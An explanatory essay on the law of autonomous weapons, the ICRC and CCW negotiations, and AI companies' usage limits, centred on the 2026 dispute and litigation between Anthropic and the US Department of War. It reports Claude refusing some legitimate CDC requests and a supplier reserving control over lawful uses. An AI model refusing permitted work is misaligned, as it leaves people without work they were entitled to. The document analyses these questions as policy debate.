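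Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine in advance whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the legal reviews in Directive 3000.09 serve a similar purpose.

An Article 36 review has three weaknesses as a check on autonomous weapons. First, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. Second, on the usual interpretation, the review covers the weapon's normal, expected use and not every possible misuse, so a munition designed to attack tanks could pass even if an operator could easily turn it on a crowd. Third, the article applies to a "new" weapon, and it is hard to decide what counts as new when engineers keep retraining the software. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton,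 2026) treats it as a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than armies can adapt. If an army retrained the munition's software every month, its lawyers would have to decide which versions differed enough to need another review.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

Existing law limits how an army may use an autonomous weapon, but does not forbid any particular type by name. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people, and would restrict the rest.

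The ban on unpredictable weapons mostly concerns failure. The draft that the UN's expert group discussed in summer 2026 already contained a version of it, which prohibited using such weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep that paragraph and add two more.

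One addition would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or contact, or whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, such as attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that they could be used in law enforcement, and that states or armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse them.

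Supporters of anti-personnel weapons can answer that better software would recognise surrender. That would weaken the argument about unlawful attacks but not the other arguments, because a drone that recognised people perfectly would be more useful to an abusive police force or a terrorist. The proposed ban therefore limits intended use, even though part of the case for it is about mistakes.

The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects are military only while someone uses them that way. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. Software that classified the bus as a target in the morning might destroy it in the afternoon, after it has gone back to carrying passengers, even if its image recognition worked correctly. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the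 summer draft did not.

The ICRC's additions would let an army keep the loitering munition, because its target description represents tanks, which are military by nature whether or not people are inside. Even the best-known proposal for restricting autonomous weapons would permit the strike on the tank crew if someone exercised enough judgment and control over it.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

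Some critics think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, even when the target is lawful and the machine makes no mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this possibility in a 2013 report. On this view, a decision to kill should involve a person who understands what it means to die and could choose not to kill. A machine lacks that understanding and matches a human being to a description, which these critics say treats the victim as an object and offends human dignity.

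In an August 2026 statement quoted by Gulf News, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line.

*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses a related objection about responsibility. Nobody can sensibly hold a weapon to account for what it does. If people let the weapon decide, they may feel less responsible, and the fear of punishment will restrain them less.

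One reply is that older weapons already kill people whom no one has considered individually. A gunner probably never sees the soldiers killed in an artillery barrage. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French research institute IFRI told AFP that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Critics can point out that most states have banned those mines, though mainly because the mines killed and maimed civilians. They can also say that a gunner at least decides where the shell will land, whereas the munition's software selects its victims.

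Another reply is that a person does decide, because the commander chose to attack tanks in a certain area and the software carried out that decision. On this view, the commander is responsible for the deaths. This is persuasive if the munition searches a single field for ten minutes, but much less so if it may search a whole province for a day, because the commander then knows very little about who will die.

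Human decisions can also lack the respect that the argument requires. A frightened or vengeful soldier may give no thought to an enemy's humanity, and officers reportedly made only a cursory check of the people Lavender listed. De Roucy-Rochegonde asks what kind of supervision would ensure that an operator exercises judgment "rather than simply providing a rubber stamp". If the thought behind a killing matters, requiring a person to press the button does not ensure that the person gives it that thought.

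The hardest objection to the dignity argument is that, if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a rule reserving killing for humans would sacrifice civilian lives to spare enemy fighters an indignity. Supporters of the argument have to accept those deaths or say how many it would take for them to abandon the rule.

The dignity argument also applies to more weapons than most governments that invoke it would like. If an anti-personnel drone decides that a soldier on foot will die, the munition's software equally decides that the tank crew will die. Saying that the software targets the vehicle and only the commander targets the crew is the kind of redescription that the cavers used about the man they blew up. Anyone who fully accepts the dignity argument therefore has reason to object to case 1, which the ICRC's additions would allow.

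### The talks in Geneva

States discuss these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. One protocol, from 1995, prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. These lasers cause this harm when they work as designed, so the convention's members have already banned one weapon for its intended effect. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

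The convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without the system's operators stepping in. The description does not depend on whether anyone intended the death, so the munition meets it in both the tank crew case and the ambulance case.

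In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari thinks the wording leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, so a weather station that sent data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery could fire without it. "Operating together" is looser, and could include any sensor or program in a network that can help find targets. Sari suggests that such components might need an Article 36 review, though it is unclear whether governments intended this.

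That could matter for programs like Maven and Lavender, which suggest targets for people to approve. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the talks have a "very narrow" agenda that leaves out much of the military use of AI, particularly for generating targets. The description might cover such a program if it were part of a network that included an autonomous weapon, but it would not cover a program that only advised human pilots.

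The rest of the report affirms that humanitarian law applies, requires human judgment and control, and sets out ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Delegates discussed its omissions at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human control. France said the subjects still to settle included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

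The report's additions to existing law mostly concern failure and control. The ICRC had asked for its two extra paragraphs partly so that the text would not "merely restate" humanitarian law, and it was still calling for binding rules after the report was adopted.

Russia told the meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It would let each state choose its methods of human control, and it expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. Russia therefore opposes new international rules on intended use and would leave the prevention of failures largely to national governments.

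The United States praised the report and wanted more work on how existing law applies and on when states should review modified weapons. It also suggested that governments voluntarily share information about their practice. These proposals would help armies use autonomous weapons lawfully and as intended, but would not take any of these weapons away from them. India also saw risks in going further and warned against stigmatising new technologies.

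Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Austria said the protocol's purpose would be to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, which is a limit on intended use. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the seven had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A compromise by Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer would have allowed two years. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

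On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed that the expert group should draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will decide after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Opposition from military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most states had favoured a binding agreement, and The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant states as countries that have the technology.

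Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Both reactions are fair, because the experts now have to write an instrument, not just discuss one, but a government that dislikes the draft can still block it or insist that it remain voluntary.

### The five cases under both sets of rules

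The table compares the American directive with the law of war and the two additions that the ICRC proposed in August.

| Case | Directive 3000.09 | Law of war | ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank crew (1) | A success | Lawful, unless the crew have surrendered or cannot fight | Permitted |
| Ambulance (2) | Unintended engagement | Ambulances are protected, and attackers must take precautions | No specific rule on errors |
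| Bystanders (3) | Unintended engagement if the harm is unacceptable | Unlawful if the expected harm is excessive | No specific rule |
| Protesters (4) | New review if the targets change substantially | Does not apply in peacetime | Prohibited, if the treaty applies in peacetime |
| Mass launch (5) | No limit on numbers | Judges each attack, not the ease of starting a war | Permitted against tanks |

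The rules protect the ambulance most, because the directive is mainly about failure and the law of war also requires care. The rules for the tank crew are also clear, but they permit the attack.

The two kinds of rule can merge when a weapon kills bystanders. The directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so the Pentagon uses a legal test to decide which side effects count as failures. If the commander predicted three deaths and the law permitted them, those deaths are not an unintended engagement, even though nobody aimed at the victims. The strike would count as one if it killed thirty people because the warhead was more powerful than the army thought.

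Like the law of war in general, the CCW in its present form does not cover riots and similar disturbances, so it does not protect protesters. Human rights law does cover these situations, and it allows lethal force only as a last resort. An autonomous munition could hardly meet that condition, but human rights law has no procedure like Article 36 for examining a weapon before a government buys it. A new CCW protocol could set a wider scope. The ICRC's wording would also help, because prohibiting the development of anti-personnel systems "in all circumstances" would keep them out of arsenals.

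Under the directive, changing the munition's targets from tanks to people would probably require new approval from senior officials. That might stop a careless local commander, but those officials answer to the government that wants the attack. If an operator acts alone, the definition of an unintended engagement is ambiguous, because it refers to what "commanders or operators" did not intend, and in this case the operator intended the attack but the commander did not.

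The rules protect least against the mass launch. The UN Charter forbids aggression with any weapon, but it does not address how cheap munitions can make a government more willing to fight a war it considers lawful. The directive would require officials to examine the munition before the army bought it, but they could approve it without asking how many the army planned to launch. The ICRC's 2021 position did include limits on the scale of use, mainly so that people could control each attack.

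Nuclear treaties deal with this sort of danger by limiting the number of weapons. New START, between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, regardless of how reliable they were. A similar cap on autonomous munitions would be much harder to verify than a limit on missiles in silos, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight.

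## Limits that AI companies set on weapons use

Even where laws and treaties do not limit a weapon, a supplier can limit it by refusing to sell AI for it. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish AI safety policies, and each has at some time ruled out certain military uses of its technology.

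A company may object that its models are not reliable enough to choose targets. This objection is about accidents, such as the strike on the ambulance (case 2), and no longer applies once the models are reliable. A company may also object to the use itself, for instance because it does not want to help a government attack protesters (case 4). Better models do not remove this objection and may make it more pressing.

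### Rules for ordinary users and for governments

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It said that some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, fitted its mission. The old ban had also covered military uses other than weapons, such as payroll software, so removing it did not in itself permit weapons. By December 2024, however, OpenAI was working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. Its October 2025 policy forbids users to develop, buy or use weapons, including conventional ones, and requires OpenAI's approval for national security work.

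In 2018, after employees protested its work on drone video for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to build weapons or other technology mainly intended to injure people. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight, respect for international law, and testing to reduce unintended or harmful outcomes. The old pledge would have barred Google from supplying the loitering munition's software, however accurate it was, but the new principles would probably allow it if Google tested the software well and the army obeyed the law. Google's generative AI policy for ordinary users forbids help with terrorism and illegal goods but has no separate rule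 on weapons.

Anthropic bars ordinary users of its Claude models from designing or making weapons. In 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but not for weapons or malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the policy for the department's users also permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

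All three companies also have frameworks for severe risks from their most capable models. The 2025 versions set thresholds for models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research, but none set a threshold for autonomous weapons. The frameworks treat weapons as a safety risk mainly when someone might make them without permission. Any limits on what an army may do appear in usage policies and contracts.

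### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department knew about the two prohibitions and did not treat them as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

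Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By the company's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that together these threats implied Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

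Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying that the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either prohibition, Fortune (2026) reported. The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If that was true, the prohibitions would have blocked little that the department wanted to do at the time, and the dispute was mainly over who had the right to impose them.

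On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk. The next day, his under secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei draft contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." Michael had written the memorandum justifying the designation.

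### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also includes the relevant part of the contract, which is less strict than the red lines.

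The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It forbids letting them control autonomous weapons on their own, but only where a law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The department's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so the clause may not cover some autonomous weapons. The clause gives no date for the policy it refers to, and Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the laws and policies of early 2026 even if they change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this claim appears to be incorrect, based on the published wording and a long line of Supreme Court decisions.

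OpenAI relies more on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It also runs its own safety software, including programs that check for forbidden uses, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. These measures would keep its models out of a drone with no radio link, like those in Zaporizhzhia. The measures are less certain to keep OpenAI's models out of a network where a cloud model picks targets and sends them to a munition, although OpenAI's checks might detect this.

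Wording added on 2 March bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. Both sides understand this to prohibit "deliberate" tracking, including with data bought from companies. The clause therefore covers only intended harm, unlike the 2016 definition of accidents, which covers unintended harm. If an analyst investigating a foreign suspect accidentally collected thousands of Americans' messages, this clause probably would not apply, though other laws might.

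Anthropic had stricter prohibitions than OpenAI but less power to enforce them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had built its limits into Claude as well as its contracts, but the district court found that the limits on the department's work were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. OpenAI accepted looser wording but kept control of software that runs while the department uses its models.

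### Which objections would lapse

Amodei was the first author of the 2016 paper that covered only accidents, and his case against autonomous weapons ten years later is also mostly about accidents. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the best AI systems are not yet reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the department to make these systems more reliable, but it declined. He adds that without proper oversight, such weapons cannot exercise the judgment of trained soldiers, and that they need guardrails that "don't exist today".

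These limits could lapse. If a future Claude rarely mistook an ambulance for a tank, and the department introduced the oversight he wanted, nothing in the statement would prevent Anthropic from helping to kill the tank crew (case 1). He doesn't say what error rate would change his mind, so Anthropic could keep its objection for a long time without giving a different reason, or drop it as soon as a new model seemed good enough.

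Amodei treats domestic surveillance differently, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". This objection gets stronger as the technology improves, because an accurate system would let a government build a picture of everyone's life. But Anthropic also raised reliability, warning the department in emails that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Anthropic also argued for limits on weapons on two grounds, that they could be abused and that its models could fail. In an essay in January, Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons together and called for "bright red lines" against abuses by democratic governments. An attack on protesters would be such an abuse even if the weapon hit only its intended targets. In the emails, however, he said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from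 "second-guessing" the department's expertise. This was probably the more diplomatic argument, because a supplier has a better claim to know when its product fails than to judge when a government should use force. It also let the department treat the disagreement as temporary, since the models could improve.

The table sorts the main statements by kind.

| Party | Statement | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
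| Anthropic, on weapons | Models are not reliable enough, and guardrails do not yet exist | Reliability |
| Anthropic, on weapons | Democracies need red lines against abuse | Use |
| Anthropic, on surveillance | Claude may collect more than the user intended | Reliability |
| Anthropic, on surveillance | It is incompatible with democratic values | Use |
| OpenAI, on weapons | No use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons | Use, as worded |
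| OpenAI, on weapons | Autonomous systems must pass tests showing that they perform as intended | Reliability |
| OpenAI, on surveillance | No deliberate surveillance of Americans | Use |
| Google, 2018 | No weapons mainly intended to injure people | Use |
| The department, on Claude | It is a "black box" that its maker could alter | Reliability |
| The department, on Claude | Suppliers must not have a veto over lawful operations | Neither: it concerns who decides |

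The department's two arguments against Claude differ from each other as much as Anthropic's do. In the memorandum, Michael warned that Claude might drift, contain hidden biases or stop working during an operation. A technical fix or independent testing could address those concerns, but not the department's complaint about a veto, which would apply even to a perfectly reliable model.

The fears about reliability also partly support Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They saw this as a reason to let the department exclude Claude, but an unpredictable model is also a poor choice for selecting human targets. If the department worried that a supplier could interfere with a model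 in use, it should have worried at least as much about OpenAI's control over its own safety software.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but her order left the department free to stop using Claude. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)).

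On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do any of these things. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model.

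The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which Judges Katsas and Rao read the law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that Anthropic met it by training each new version of Claude to behave in a certain way.

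Even the legal meaning of a supply chain risk depended on whether the definition included intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive because the surrounding words in the law include "sabotage". She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

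The appeals court held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether supplying it for them would be wrong. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in late November. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was preparing to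 move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month.

### Elected governments and private suppliers

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued for the government that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). One reason for this view is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The same reasoning supports leaving authorised harm out of the definition of AI safety.

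The department also worried that a commander under missile attack might not have time to call Anthropic for an exception to one of its limits. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to make such calls in real time. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

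Models sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of its requests until Anthropic arranged a solution. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology that a mission depends on.

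One reply is that refusing to sell is not a veto. Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and he offered to help it switch to another supplier. Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business. They disagree about whether a company may sell its model for some lawful uses and withhold it for others. Ordinary contracts often contain such conditions, and the department could have refused Anthropic's. The reply would be weaker if every company with a comparable model imposed the same limit, because the department could not then buy one without it. Hegseth said that the department had many other suppliers.

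Another reply is that the law lags behind what AI can do. For example, Amodei says that American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Agencies once learned little about most people from such records, because nobody had time to read them all. AI can combine them into a detailed account of each person's life, a use that Congress probably did not consider when it wrote the law.

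What counts as "lawful" for autonomous weapons depends partly on rules that the customer writes, because the department can revise Directive 3000.09 itself. Congress has required it to report any change within 30 days, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. These reporting requirements help legislators supervise the department, but they do not prohibit any weapon. An elected government's authority is more convincing when the legislature sets the limits than when the department that wants the weapon sets them.

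The department's case is also stronger against Anthropic's objection to surveillance of citizens than against its concern that Claude can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Whether a democracy should surveil its citizens is a political question, and a company that answers it for the whole country is claiming a good deal of influence. Claude's accuracy is a technical matter that elections don't settle. The department can test the model for itself, but a supplier that expects its product to kill the wrong people has an ordinary reason not to sell it for that purpose.

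A single company's refusal may still achieve little. It would not have prevented a strike like the one in Minab, where people chose the target, and a government that loses one supplier can turn to another. Some employees of Anthropic's competitors wanted similar limits at their own companies. More than 100 people at Google signed a letter in February asking for them. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.
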